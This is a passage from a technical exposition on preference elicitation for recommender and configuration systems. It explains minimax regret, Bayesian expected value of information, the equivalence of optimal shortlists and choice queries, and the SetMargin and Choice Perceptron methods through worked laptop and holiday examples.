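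Fink's participants judged for themselves how well the profiles matched their interests. That is a reasonable test for an app that suggests activities one by one. A solver that builds a holiday under a budget also needs information about how much of one thing the user would give up for another. A user can give five stars to both the beach and the city, but those ratings don't show how much time at one she would trade for time in the other.

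## Choosing questions to limit the worst-case loss

After a few answers, many different weights still fit what the user has said, and they may favour different configurations. The program has to recommend one anyway and decide what to ask next. One way to do both is to calculate the most the user could lose from each recommendation and keep that loss small.

Suppose the laptop program has only a range for each weight: 4 to 6 for M, 1 to 5 for S and 2 to 5 for L. The user's true weights of 5, 3 and 4 lie inside these ranges. If the program recommends ML, she could lose at most 3 points by not getting MS, which would happen if the screen is worth 5 and the light body 2. Recommending MS is riskier, because she could lose 4 points by not getting ML if the light body is worth 5 and the screen 1.

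### Minimax regret

Let W be the region of weights that fit everything the program knows, and let u(y; w) be the utility of configuration y under weights w. The *pairwise maximum regret* of recommending y when the user could have had y′ is

R(y, y′) = max over w in W of [u(y′; w) − u(y; w)].

The *maximum regret* of y is its largest pairwise regret against any feasible configuration:

MR(y) = max over feasible y′ of R(y, y′).

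*Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any recommendation can achieve:

MMR = min over feasible y of MR(y).

Boutilier and colleagues describe the two maximisations as the work of an imaginary adversary, who sees the recommendation and then picks the weights and the alternative that make it look worst. For the three laptops with two extras, the numbers are:

| Recommendation | Regret against ML | Against MS | Against SL | Maximum regret |
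|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| MS | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SL | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The other four laptops have a maximum regret of 6 or more, so minimax regret is 3. As long as the ranges are right and the shop's selection stays the same, the user loses at most 3 points by choosing ML. Under her true weights she loses nothing, but the program can't determine that yet.

It therefore asks her to choose between ML and MS, the alternative that produces the worst-case loss. She picks ML, so w_L ≥ w_S, and MS can no longer beat ML. The most she could now lose is 1 point, against SL, if the screen is worth 5 and the memory 4. The program asks "ML or SL?", she picks ML again, and minimax regret drops to 0. ML is now the best laptop under every set of weights that fits her answers, although each weight could still lie anywhere in its original range and 62% of the original combinations remain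 possible.

If she had picked MS in the first question, minimax regret would also have fallen to 1, with MS as the new recommendation.

### Computing it without a list

The table compares every laptop with every other, which is impossible with 62 billion rental cars. A solver can get the same result from the constraints.

The adversary's problem is the easier one. When the program knows only a range for each weight, the worst case gives every extra that the alternative adds its highest possible weight, and every extra that it drops its lowest. Against a recommendation of ML, the solver therefore has to

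maximise 5x_S − 4(1 − x_M) − 2(1 − x_L), subject to x_M + x_S + x_L ≤ 2.

The answer is MS, with a value of 5 − 2 = 3. This problem is no larger than finding the best laptop under known weights.

Choosing the recommendation is harder, because it has to hold up against every alternative. Written as "minimise m, subject to m ≥ R(y, y′) for every feasible y′", the problem has one constraint for each configuration. Boutilier and colleagues get around this with *constraint generation*, which adds the adversary's configurations one at a time:

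1. Give the adversary a single configuration to choose from.
2. Find the recommendation with the smallest maximum regret against the adversary's current choices.
3. Search the whole feasible set for the configuration that makes this recommendation look worst.
4. If the regret in step 3 is larger than in step 2, add that configuration to the adversary's choices and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

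Starting from SL, the laptop example takes three rounds:

| Adversary's choices | Best recommendation | Regret against these choices | Regret against all laptops | Worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL | SL | 0 | 5 | ML |
| SL, ML | ML | 1 | 3 | MS |
| SL, ML, MS | ML | 3 | 3 | MS |

The third column is a lower bound on minimax regret, because the adversary is missing some options, and the fourth is an upper bound, because the program could always stop and recommend that laptop. When the two are equal, they give the exact minimax regret. If time runs short, the program can stop earlier, and the minimax regret will be somewhere between them.

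In the car-rental problem, Boutilier and colleagues needed only 63 of the 62 billion possible constraints, and the computation took 15 seconds on a 2006 desktop computer. The house-purchase problem needed seven constraints and half a second. Nothing guarantees that so few constraints will be enough. In random test problems, both the time and the number of constraints grew exponentially with the number of components, but problems with 30 components still needed only 47 constraints on average, out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶. The computation also gets easier as the user answers questions, because narrower ranges rule out more alternatives and the program can reuse the constraints from the previous question.

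Comparisons complicate the adversary's problem. Once the program knows that w_L ≥ w_S, the adversary can't set the two weights separately, so the solver has to choose the weights and the configuration together. The objective then contains products of two unknowns, such as w_S x_S, which a linear program does not allow. The remedy is to replace the product with a new variable p_S and two constraints, p_S ≤ 5x_S and p_S ≤ w_S. Without the screen, p_S can't exceed 0. With it, p_S can rise to w_S, and the solver raises it that far because it is maximising. (This version of the trick requires weights that are never negative.)

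### Which question to ask next

The *halve-largest-gap* strategy is to ask about the weight with the widest range, splitting that range in the middle. For the laptop, the question would be whether a bright screen is worth at least 3 points. The strategy's advantage is that it guarantees a low minimax regret after enough questions. In the laptop example, minimax regret can't exceed the total width of the ranges, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, and every three questions at least halve that total. With n weights and a total width of m, about n × log₂(m/ε) questions bring minimax regret down to ε or less. By this formula, getting the laptop's minimax regret down to 1 could take ten questions, whereas one well-chosen comparison was enough.

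Halve-largest-gap wastes questions because it ignores which options are feasible. Suppose the program also had a weight, somewhere between 0 and 10, for an extra that no available laptop can have. It would ask about that weight first, although the answer couldn't affect the recommendation.

The *current-solution* strategy limits questions to the current recommendation and the adversary's best alternative. With yes-or-no questions about single weights, it splits the widest range among the weights that enter either configuration. With comparisons, it shows the user both configurations, as the laptop program did. If she prefers the recommendation, that alternative can no longer cause any regret. If she prefers the alternative, minimax regret may stay the same, but the answer usually rules out many possible weights.

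A strategy called *optimistic-pessimistic* needs less computation. It replaces the adversary with two ordinary optimisation problems. One finds the configuration with the highest possible utility, and the other finds the one with the highest guaranteed utility. The program then asks about the utility parameter with the widest range in either configuration.

Boutilier and colleagues tested these strategies on simulated users who answered yes-or-no questions about single parameters without mistakes. On small problems with ten components, they could also afford to work out how much each possible midpoint question would reduce regret, averaged over both answers, and ask the best one. The current-solution and optimistic-pessimistic strategies did almost as well at a fraction of the cost. On the two large problems, where that exhaustive check was out of reach, the current-solution strategy gave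 these results, averaged over 45 runs:

| | Car rental | House purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret at the start, relative to the best utility | 18% | 40% |
| Minimax regret later | under 2% after 80 questions | under 5% after about 120 |
| Seconds per question, current solution | 83 | 14 |
| Seconds per question, current solution with a time limit | 5 | 5 |
| Seconds per question, optimistic-pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.1 |

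The five-second limit made the questions no less effective. Optimistic-pessimistic did about as well as current-solution on houses and nearly as well on cars, while halve-largest-gap did much worse on cars. (Boutilier and colleagues give the car model 150 parameters in this experiment, but 435 where they first describe it.)

Eighty questions is a lot for someone renting a car. Boutilier and colleagues accept that the 160 questions needed to reduce regret almost to zero in the car problem may be too many for ordinary shopping, but argue that they are reasonable when the stakes are high. The percentages are upper limits on the loss, so the actual loss may have been small much earlier. These results are therefore not comparable with the query counts for SetMargin, which are based on true regret.

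### Groups of components

These experiments relied on the assumption that the subutilities of different groups of components share a common scale. Braziunas and Boutilier set that scale by asking questions about complete configurations. They give each group an unknown scale factor, which is multiplied by a combination of local values between 0 and 1.

Regret now depends on products of unknown scale factors and unknown local values. But each answer about local values concerns only one group, and the scale factors are never negative, so the solver can first find the worst case within each group. It then treats the results as fixed numbers while it looks for the worst scale factors and the worst alternative. The remaining problem is again a mixed-integer linear program.

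Their current-solution strategy also accounts for how much each weight matters. The score for a question about a local value is half the width of the value's range, multiplied by the group's scale factor and by how strongly the value counts in the difference between the recommendation and the alternative. A question about a value with a wide range therefore scores low if the value's group is unimportant.

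On a car-rental problem with 378 parameters, average minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, each followed by about a second of computing. Questions about small groups were enough to reach 0.05, but only strategies that also asked about complete configurations brought regret to zero. Local comparisons, the easiest questions for a user to answer, worked well for about the first ten questions but reduced regret more slowly after that. The simulated users and starting ranges differed from those in the earlier experiment, so the smaller number of questions doesn't show that the newer method is faster.

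### Cutting the region of weights in half

*Polyhedral methods*, which come from market research, focus on the weights themselves. They are named after the flat-sided region W, which is a polyhedron. They look for a comparison that cuts W near the middle and across its longest direction, so that either answer removes roughly half of it. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) credits the original method to Toubia and colleagues, who designed it for utilities that are weighted sums. Halve-largest-gap is the special case in which the region is always a box.

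Shrinking the region of possible weights does not always improve the recommendation. In the laptop example, the answer to "ML or MS?" removes 37.5% of the region. The answer to "ML or SL?" then removes only about 1% of the remainder, but it reduces minimax regret from 1 to 0. A method that selects questions to split the region evenly would select a different one. For this reason, Boutilier and colleagues argue that polyhedral methods alone are unsuitable when constraints determine which configurations exist.

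### A test with real users

The simulations can't show whether people understand recommendations based on minimax regret or will put up with the questions. In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) studied both with 40 users of UTPREF, which helps students find rental accommodation. The system keeps an incomplete model of each user's utility over groups of attributes and recommends the accommodation with the smallest maximum regret.

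*Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) summarised what was probably the same study while it was under review. Users found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, and were very satisfied with the interaction. The system led them to near-optimal choices with much less time and effort than searching a small database took. They found some kinds of question more acceptable than others.

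He also concluded that additive utility was unrealistic, but that the earlier work's machinery for eliciting grouped utilities correctly was "overkill". His summary contains no figures, and the users were choosing from existing listings, so the study is better evidence that people accept the approach than that it works when a solver has to build the option.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Minimax regret gives barely possible weights as much influence as likely ones, and critics have long considered it too cautious. In the laptop example, if all weights in the original ranges were equally likely, a user who had chosen ML over MS would also choose ML over SL about 99% of the time. Asking the second question would raise the expected utility of the recommendation by only about 0.003 points, which is hardly worth her time unless she wants certainty.

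Boutilier and colleagues give several reasons to use minimax regret despite its pessimism. Realistic probabilities for people's utilities are hard to obtain and compute with, while ranges are easier. If the true weights lie in W, maximum regret is an upper limit on the expected loss, whatever the probabilities. Some clients also want a guarantee. In procurement, for example, buyers have objected to even a small chance of missing savings. Finally, Boutilier and colleagues argue that a few questions reduce minimax regret so far that its pessimism hardly matters. Their own experiments used 80 to 120 questions, which makes this argument less convincing for a shopper.

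A method can also combine probabilities with guarantees. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using probabilities to choose the questions and regret to choose the recommendation. Their suggestion builds on Wang and Boutilier's earlier paper, *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*.

Minimax regret is at least less cautious than *maximin*, which picks the option with the highest guaranteed utility. Boutilier compares the two on three options, whose utilities depend on which of three sets of weights is the true one:

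| Option | First weights | Second weights | Third weights | Lowest utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The maximin choice is C, which avoids a possible loss of 1 point but risks losing 6. The minimax regret choice is B, which is never more than 1 point below the best option.

Another criticism is that adding an option can change the recommendation even when the program doesn't recommend the new option. Suppose X is worth 5 points under one set of weights and 2 under another, while Y is worth 3 and 5. The maximum regret is 3 for X and 2 for Y, so the program recommends Y. Now add Z, worth 8 and 0. The maximum regrets become 3 for X, 5 for Y and 5 for Z, so the program recommends X instead. This is an odd way to choose between X and Y. Once minimax regret reaches zero, however, removing unchosen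 options can't change the recommendation, because the recommended option is the best under all the remaining weights.

### Contradictory and mistaken answers

All these methods treat each answer as a strict constraint. Suppose a user prefers MS to ML, ML to SL, and SL to MS. Her answers require w_S > w_L, w_M > w_S and w_L > w_M. No weights satisfy all three, so the region W is empty and the program can't calculate regret for any laptop, even though a single mistaken answer could explain the contradiction.

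Boutilier and colleagues avoid this by never asking a question whose answer could contradict earlier answers. A question about the middle of a range always meets this condition. A comparison between the current recommendation and the adversary's alternative does too, because until minimax regret reaches zero, some remaining weights favour the recommendation and others favour the alternative. In the example, the program would never ask the third question, since the first two answers already imply that MS beats SL.

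This keeps the region from becoming empty, but it also means the program can't notice when a user answers wrongly, and its guarantee may then be false. A user who gets only 1% of answers wrong has a 55% chance of making at least one mistake in 80 questions. Boutilier and colleagues say that robustness to users' typical errors is critical if such tools are to be widely used.

Some errors are systematic. Questions that bound a weight often involve gambles, and interpreting the answers requires assuming that people take probabilities at face value. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites strong psychological evidence that people may systematically depart from this assumption. Suppose the laptop user treats an 80% chance as if it were 60%. She is offered either SL for certain or an 80% chance of ML, with no extras otherwise. She takes SL because its 7 points exceed 60% of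 ML's 9. The program concludes that SL is worth at least 80% of ML, or 7.2 points if it already knows that ML is worth 9. This rules out her true weights, even though she answered honestly.

Zhang and colleagues adapt the polyhedral method to learn both how a person distorts probabilities and how she values outcomes, though they tested it only on synthetic answers. For users who make many mistakes, they point to an extension of the polyhedral method by Sauré and Vielma that uses ellipsoids.

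## Choosing questions by their expected value

Worst-case methods can be too cautious, and a single wrong answer can distort their results. *Bayesian* elicitation addresses both problems by using a probability distribution over the weights. It requires a starting distribution, called the *prior*, which a shop might estimate from earlier customers.

Suppose a laptop shop's records suggest three types of customer. The table shows how common each type is, its weights for M, S and L, and its utility for each laptop with two extras:

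| Type | Probability | Weights (M, S, L) | ML | MS | SL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5, 3, 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 0.4 | 5, 4, 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 0.3 | 2, 5, 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | | 4.1, 4.0, 3.6 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 7.6 |

The last row averages over the types, weighted by their probabilities. A laptop's average utility is its *expected utility*. The program recommends MS, which has the highest expected utility (8.1), although only type B likes it best. Because utility is a weighted sum, calculating it from the average weights gives the same result (4.1 + 4.0 = 8.1). A solver can therefore find the best recommendation by treating the average weights as the true ones.

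### What a question is worth

Each answer changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(w given the answer) ∝ P(answer given w) × P(w).

The new distribution is the *posterior*. Suppose the program asks "MS or SL?" and customers make no mistakes. Types A and B pick MS, and type C picks SL. A customer who picks SL must be type C, so the program recommends SL, which is worth 9 to her. A customer who picks MS is type A with probability 3/7 and type B with probability 4/7. MS is still the best recommendation for her, with an expected utility of 8.57. The program's expected utility is therefore 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 8.57 = 8.7 if it asks the question, compared with 8.1 if it doesn't.

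The difference of 0.6 points is the question's *expected value of information*, or EVOI. For any question q with possible answers a,

EVOI(q) = [sum over a of P(a) × max over y of EU(y given a)] − max over y of EU(y),

where EU is expected utility and y ranges over the feasible configurations. The program asks the question with the highest EVOI, and it can stop once no question is worth the trouble of answering. A question that can't change the recommendation has an EVOI of zero, however much it reveals about the weights.

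### The best shortlist is also the best question

Instead of asking a question, the shop could simply show the customer a shortlist and let her take what she likes. The *expected utility of a selection* is what she can expect to get by picking from the shortlist. If she makes no mistakes, it is

EUS(S) = sum over w of P(w) × max over y in S of u(y; w).

Each pair of laptops can serve as a shortlist or as a question:

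| Pair | As a shortlist | As a question, followed by a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| MS and SL | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| ML and SL | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| ML and MS | 8.4 | 8.4 |

MS and SL are the best pair in both columns. ML and MS have the highest expected utilities individually but make the worst pair, because neither suits type C.

This is an instance of a general theorem, which Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, first proved, and which Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, extended. It has four premises:

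1. The customer wants one configuration in the end, so a shortlist is worth as much to her as the option she picks from it.
2. She always picks the option that is best for her.
3. After her answer, the program recommends the configuration with the highest expected utility.
4. Only one question remains, and it asks her to choose from k feasible configurations, the same number as on the shortlist.

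The theorem is that a shortlist with the highest expected utility of a selection is then also a choice query with the highest EVOI. It holds for any prior, and utility need not be a weighted sum. However, the expectations depend on the program's prior, so if the prior is wrong, the shortlist and the question may both be poor.

The first of the proof's three steps shows that a set of options is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a shortlist, because once the customer has picked an option, the program can recommend that option or something better.

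Second, any question can be turned into a shortlist that is worth at least as much. The shortlist replaces each option with whatever the program would recommend if the customer picked it. For "ML or SL?", the program would recommend MS to a customer who picks ML and SL to one who picks SL, so the shortlist is MS and SL. Each customer can then take the laptop the program would have recommended to her, or the other one if she likes it better.

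Third, no question is worth more than the best shortlist used as a question. If one were, then by the second step it would yield a shortlist worth at least as much as that question. By the first step, the best shortlist is worth no more as a shortlist than as a question, so the new shortlist would be better than the best one, which is impossible.

The replacement step also shows that questions about hypothetical products are unnecessary under these premises. If a question includes laptops the shop can't build, the replacement turns it into a question about real laptops, and the new question's expected value is at least as high.

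### Finding a good set quickly

The theorem saves computation because a shortlist is easier to evaluate than a question. To evaluate a question directly, the program has to find the best recommendation after every possible answer. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reported that, in a test with 506 options, an exact search took two weeks over questions and two days over shortlists.

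A greedy method took less than a second. It starts with the best single option and repeatedly adds the option that most raises the selection's expected utility. This works well because the expected utility of a selection is *submodular*, meaning that an option adds no more to a selection than to a smaller selection contained in it. For example, MS adds 0.7 points to a selection of ML alone, but only 0.4 to one of ML and SL. A greedy selection of k options always has at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best possible expected utility, which is 75% for pairs and never less than 63%.

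This guarantee is weak because it applies to total utility, not to the gain from asking. In the laptop example, it promises only 75% of 8.7, or about 6.5, which is less than the 8.1 that the program gets without asking anything. Greedy choice finds the best pair here, but it doesn't always. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with two equally common types of customer, video editors who care only about speed and travellers who care only about battery life. Two extreme laptops suit one type each, and two moderate laptops suit both types fairly well. The best shortlist is the two extremes, which is worth 1.0. The greedy method starts with a moderate laptop and ends with a pair worth 0.8. The two individually best laptops are both moderate, and as a pair they are worth only 0.6.

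*Query iteration* is an algorithm that starts with any set and repeats the replacement step from the proof until the set's value stops rising. In the test with 506 options it took 0.05 seconds. It can get stuck on a set that isn't the best, so the starting set matters. One good way to choose the starting set is to draw a few sets of weights from the distribution and take the favourite option under each.

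### When customers make mistakes

How much of the theorem holds depends on the response model. If every wrong option has the same small probability of being picked, the result still holds for sets of *at most* k options. Smaller sets have to be included because each extra option gives the customer another chance to make a mistake.

Under the Plackett–Luce model, where mistakes are more likely between similar options, the best shortlist is a nearly optimal question. For pairs, its value is within 0.279/α of the best question's, where α is again the customer's reliability. The bound is finite because large mistakes are rare. If the utilities of two options differ by z, the expected loss from choosing wrongly is z / (1 + exp(αz)), which is largest when z is about 1.28/α and the customer errs 22% of the time.

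With α = 1, mistakes reduce the value of "MS or SL?" from 0.6 to about 0.35 points, though it remains both the best question and the best shortlist. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same α, the best question is not the best shortlist. The best question is worth 0.020, while the best shortlist, used as a question, is worth only 0.005. This difference is within the bound of 0.279, which is far too loose to be useful at that noise level.

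In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) proved a similar bound for designs with continuous settings, such as computer animations of fire. Their method shows the options that would make the best shortlist if people made no mistakes. It found better designs than the competing methods on all but one of their test problems. In their tests, showing four options at a time reduced regret faster than showing two.

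### The same result for worst-case regret

The theorem has a counterpart without probabilities. The *setwise maximum regret* of a shortlist is the most a customer could lose by choosing her best option from the shortlist instead of from all configurations. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that a shortlist that minimises this loss, when used as a question, also minimises the worst-case minimax regret left after the answer. If the shop knew the three types of customer but not how common they are, a customer could lose 2 points if it recommended MS. With a shortlist of MS and SL she could lose at most 1 point, and asking her to choose between them leaves a minimax regret of at most 1.

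The result can improve on the current-solution strategy, which compares the recommendation with the adversary's alternative. In an example with five options, minimax regret starts at 0.5. In the worst case, the current-solution question reduces it to 0.10, while three other pairs tie for best and reduce it to 0.07. One of the three is the best shortlist, which doesn't include the current recommendation. This version of the theorem requires error-free answers, as minimax regret does.

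### Is there really no trade-off?

In recommender systems, *exploitation* means showing what the user will probably like, and *exploration* means showing what will teach the system most about her. The 2011 paper's subtitle, "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!", is true of the next question under the theorem's premises, but it needn't be true of a longer conversation.

Consider four equally likely travellers and their utilities for four holidays:

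| Traveller | Skiing | Rome | Florence | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skier | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rome lover | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Florence lover | 0 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Venice lover | 0 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

With one question left, the best pair is skiing and Rome, worth 8.5 on average. Rome and Florence are worth only 7, because the skier hates both. With two questions left, the program should start with Rome and Florence, even though they are the worse shortlist. The skier slightly prefers Florence, so "Rome or Florence?" splits the four travellers into two pairs, and a second question then identifies everyone's favourite, for a result of 10. Starting with "Skiing or Rome?" separates the skier from the other three, but one more question cannot tell all three apart, so the expected result is 9.25.

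Planning several questions ahead is impractical for all but trivial problems because there are too many possible conversations. Looking only one question ahead may lose little. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, simulated users choosing among 1,682 films. An exhaustive search for the best next question did best for the first two questions, but needed six to reduce regret to a tenth of its starting value. A simple method that showed the favourites of two randomly drawn users needed five. Vendrov and colleagues think the short horizon is the likely reason, though a difference of one question is weak evidence. Astudillo and colleagues proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the expected regret of their one-step method falls to zero as the number of questions grows.

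The theorem also compares only questions that ask the user to choose among k options. A rating or an open question might reveal more, and the theorem doesn't account for the effort of reading a longer list.

### Results with simulated users

Viappiani and Boutilier tested the Bayesian methods on 187 student rentals described by ten features. With error-free comparisons, the greedy method found the best rental in roughly 10 to 15 questions, almost as quickly as an exact search for the best pair. With sets of three and mistakes that followed a Plackett–Luce model, it needed about five questions at α = 20 and about twelve at α = 5.

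On the 506 items of a Boston housing dataset, the greedy method got stuck on a suboptimal item in a few of the runs with frequent mistakes, while query iteration did well. This suggests that the greedy guarantee matters less in practice than the quality of the search. The tests favoured both methods because the program's prior was the same distribution from which the experimenters drew the users, and a real shop's prior would be less accurate.

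Only the regret-based methods had to build configurations. The test problems had 15 yes-or-no components, 30 random constraints and, on average, more than 5,000 feasible configurations. With sets of two, the exact method reduced minimax regret the most over the first 30 questions, but approximations that took less time to compute then overtook it. The exact method's computing time rose from 0.75 seconds for a set of two to 742 seconds for a set of five, while the fastest approximation took 0.2 seconds for a set of five.

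### Why large configuration problems are hard

One difficulty is that the posterior distribution no longer has a simple formula after a few comparisons, so the program represents it by a large sample of possible weights. Viappiani and Boutilier used 50,000 samples and had to draw new ones every four to eight questions, which took 30 to 60 seconds.

Searching for a question is a bigger obstacle. The personal-computer problem has 710,400 combinations of parts, which make about 252 billion pairs before the compatibility rules exclude any. A solver can find a single recommendation from the average weights, but to find a question it has to track which option each sampled customer would pick, because different customers pick different options. With 1,000 sampled customers and two options, that could add 2,000 yes-or-no variables.

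Vendrov and colleagues avoid searching over pairs by treating products as if they could vary continuously. Their method gradually adjusts two or more imaginary products to increase EVOI, then replaces them with real ones, using the same replacement step as query iteration. With a million books, 500 sampled users and sets of five, the fastest version took one second per question, compared with 18 seconds for the greedy method. But the questions were somewhat less useful. In the tests on books, the first had an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods. The final step still scans the whole list of products. A solver could replace this scan when utility is a weighted sum, but Vendrov and colleagues tested only listed items.

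Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, dispense with the list. They replace EVOI with *pairwise expected regret*, the average over the distribution of how much better y′ is than y, counting zero when it is worse:

PER(y, y′) = average over w of max(0, u(y′; w) − u(y; w)).

The program recommends the configuration that minimizes the maximum expected regret against any alternative, and asks the user to compare it with the alternative that gives this maximum. In the laptop example, the expected regret of MS is 0.6 against SL and 0.3 against ML, so the question is again "MS or SL?". PER(y, y′) equals the expected utility of a selection from y and y′ minus the expected utility of y alone, so the alternative is always the option that the greedy method would add to the recommendation.

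To keep the integer program small, Bourdache and colleagues draw 100 sets of preference weights, group them into 20 clusters and use only the cluster centres. They then generate alternatives one at a time, as in the minimax regret computation. One test problem was to pack a knapsack from 100 items under a weight limit, with about 2⁹⁹ feasible selections and five unknown preference weights. Their method took about four seconds per question and asked at most 15. The final recommendation averaged at least 98% of the best possible utility when simulated users answered 16% of questions wrongly, and at least 96% when they answered 24% wrongly. A minimax regret method that treated the same unreliable answers as strict constraints did not exceed 94% in any of the 50 problems, and stayed at or below 90% in three quarters of them.

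That is strong evidence for allowing for mistakes, but the test was easier than its 2⁹⁹ possible selections make it seem. Each simulated user cared about only one of the five objectives, and the program was given the correct model of how mistakes arose. Twenty cluster centres may be enough to represent a distribution over five weights but too few for the computer and car problems, which have dozens or hundreds. Defresne and colleagues estimate a single set of weights instead of a distribution, using maximum likelihood to choose the weights that make the user's answers most probable.

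## Building each question with a solver

Bayesian methods work poorly on large configuration problems because they track so many possible weights, and minimax regret fails when a person's answers contradict each other. Two methods avoid both difficulties by keeping far fewer guesses at the person's weights. SetMargin, by Teso and colleagues, usually keeps two to four sets of weights, and the Choice Perceptron, by Dragone and colleagues, keeps one. In both, a solver builds the options in each question and the final recommendation.

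*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) had already used a solver to build pairs of options while allowing for mistaken answers. Its features were logical conditions, such as a travel time under five hours. It selected the few conditions that mattered to the user by penalizing non-zero weights.

### SetMargin: guesses that disagree

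SetMargin looks for k sets of weights that all fit the user's answers but favour different configurations. It then asks her to compare those configurations.

Suppose each laptop weight lies between 0 and 10, and the user has picked ML over MS. With k = 2, the solver finds these two guesses:

| | Weights (M, S, L) | Best laptop |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 10, 0, 10 | ML |
| Second guess | 0, 5, 10 | SL |

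In both guesses, the light body is worth more than the screen, as her answer requires. Memory is worth more than the screen in only one of them, so the next question is "ML or SL?", the same question that minimax regret led to.

The solver chooses the weights w₁ to w_k and the configurations y₁ to y_k together, by maximising

μ − λ₁ × (total slack) − λ₂ × (sum of all weights) + λ₃ × (u(y₁; w₁) + … + u(y_k; w_k)).

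The four terms stand for margin, slack, sparsity and quality, and the constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set their relative importance.

The *margin* μ is the lead that the right option must have in every comparison. Under each guess, an option the user chose must beat the one she rejected by at least μ. Each guess must also prefer its own configuration to those of the other guesses by at least μ:

u(yᵢ; wᵢ) − u(yⱼ; wᵢ) ≥ μ for every pair of different guesses i and j.

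This constraint keeps the guesses apart. As long as μ is above zero, it also excludes questions with an obvious answer, such as "ML or L alone?", because SetMargin doesn't allow negative weights, so no guess can give a laptop a higher score for lacking an extra.

In the example, the highest possible margin μ is 5. In the second guess, the screen's value must be at least μ above the memory's, and the light body's value must be at least μ above the screen's. Both gaps have to fit within a range of 10.

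*Slack* is the amount by which an answer may fall short of the margin. It lets the program carry on after the three contradictory answers that left minimax regret with no possible weights. With slacks ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, those answers become

w_S − w_L ≥ μ − ε₁, w_M − w_S ≥ μ − ε₂ and w_L − w_M ≥ μ − ε₃.

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3μ − (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃), so the slack must total at least 3μ. If λ₁ is 1 or more, the best solution for a single guess sets the margin and the slack to zero and makes all three weights equal. The program has learned nothing from the three answers, but it can ask another question.

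*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a different way to handle contradictions, used by Bertsimas and O'Hair. Their integer program includes yes-or-no "flip" variables, which let it treat a limited number of past answers as wrong. Flipping any one of the three answers above would make them consistent.

The *sparsity* term pushes a weight towards zero unless something else in the problem keeps it higher. In the first guess, the screen could be worth anything from 0 to 5 without breaking a constraint, so this term sets it to 0.

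The *quality* term favours configurations that are good under their own guess. In the example, six pairs of laptops reach the margin of 5, including "M alone or S alone?". The solver picks ML and SL because their utilities, 20 and 15, have the highest total.

Every five rounds, the program readjusts the three constants by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the user's answers and checking how well the rest predict them. When the questions end, it solves the problem once more with k = 1 to get a single recommendation.

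### Making the problem linear

The constraint that keeps the guesses apart multiplies unknown weights by unknown components. A new variable p replaces each product of a weight w and a component x, as in the minimax regret computation.

When p belongs to a guess's own configuration, the same two upper limits are enough:

p ≤ 10x and p ≤ w.

When p belongs to another guess's configuration, the solver gains by making it small, so it needs lower limits instead:

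p ≥ 0 and p ≥ w − 10(1 − x).

If w is 5, the last constraint requires p ≥ 5 when the configuration has the component. When the configuration lacks it, the constraint requires only p ≥ −5, so p can fall to 0. The solver sometimes leaves p higher than necessary, but this does no harm because the true gap between the configurations is then at least as large as required.

The personal-computer problem has 76 yes-or-no features. With k = 2, the solver uses 152 yes-or-no variables and 304 products instead of searching through billions of pairs. The number of products grows with the square of k, reaching 1,216 for k = 4. Price needs no extra variables because it is the sum of the parts' prices, so the program can distribute the weight on price across the weights on the parts.

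SetMargin can't handle a numerical feature that isn't such a sum. It also needs a reversed feature, such as "quiet fan", for anything the user dislikes.

### How SetMargin performed

Teso and colleagues compared SetMargin with three Bayesian methods on test problems with 27 and 256 configurations. They drew 20 simulated users from each of four distributions. When every feature mattered to the users, SetMargin did as well as the others in much less time. When 80% of the weights were zero, it also needed fewer questions, as expected, since it was the only method with a sparsity term.

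SetMargin needed 50 to 70 questions to get within 10% of the best personal computer, again with 80% of the weights at zero. That is less than one question per feature, but still a lot to ask someone buying a computer. Teso and colleagues point out that a seller could ask fewer by restricting the range of machines. They judged the problem far beyond the reach of Bayesian methods and did not run any on it.

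Teso and colleagues put the size of this problem at more than 700,000 configurations, Defresne and colleagues at about 60,000 feasible machines, and Dragone and colleagues at "thousands".

These tests were only a mild test of how well SetMargin tolerates users' mistakes, because the simulated users followed Guo and Sanner's response model and probably made most of their mistakes when they valued two options almost equally.

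### The Choice Perceptron: one guess, corrected after each answer

The Choice Perceptron doesn't solve an optimisation problem to learn the weights. After each answer, it applies the update rule from the first laptop example, now with a step size and an average over the rejected options:

new w = w + η × (features of the chosen option − average features of the rejected options).

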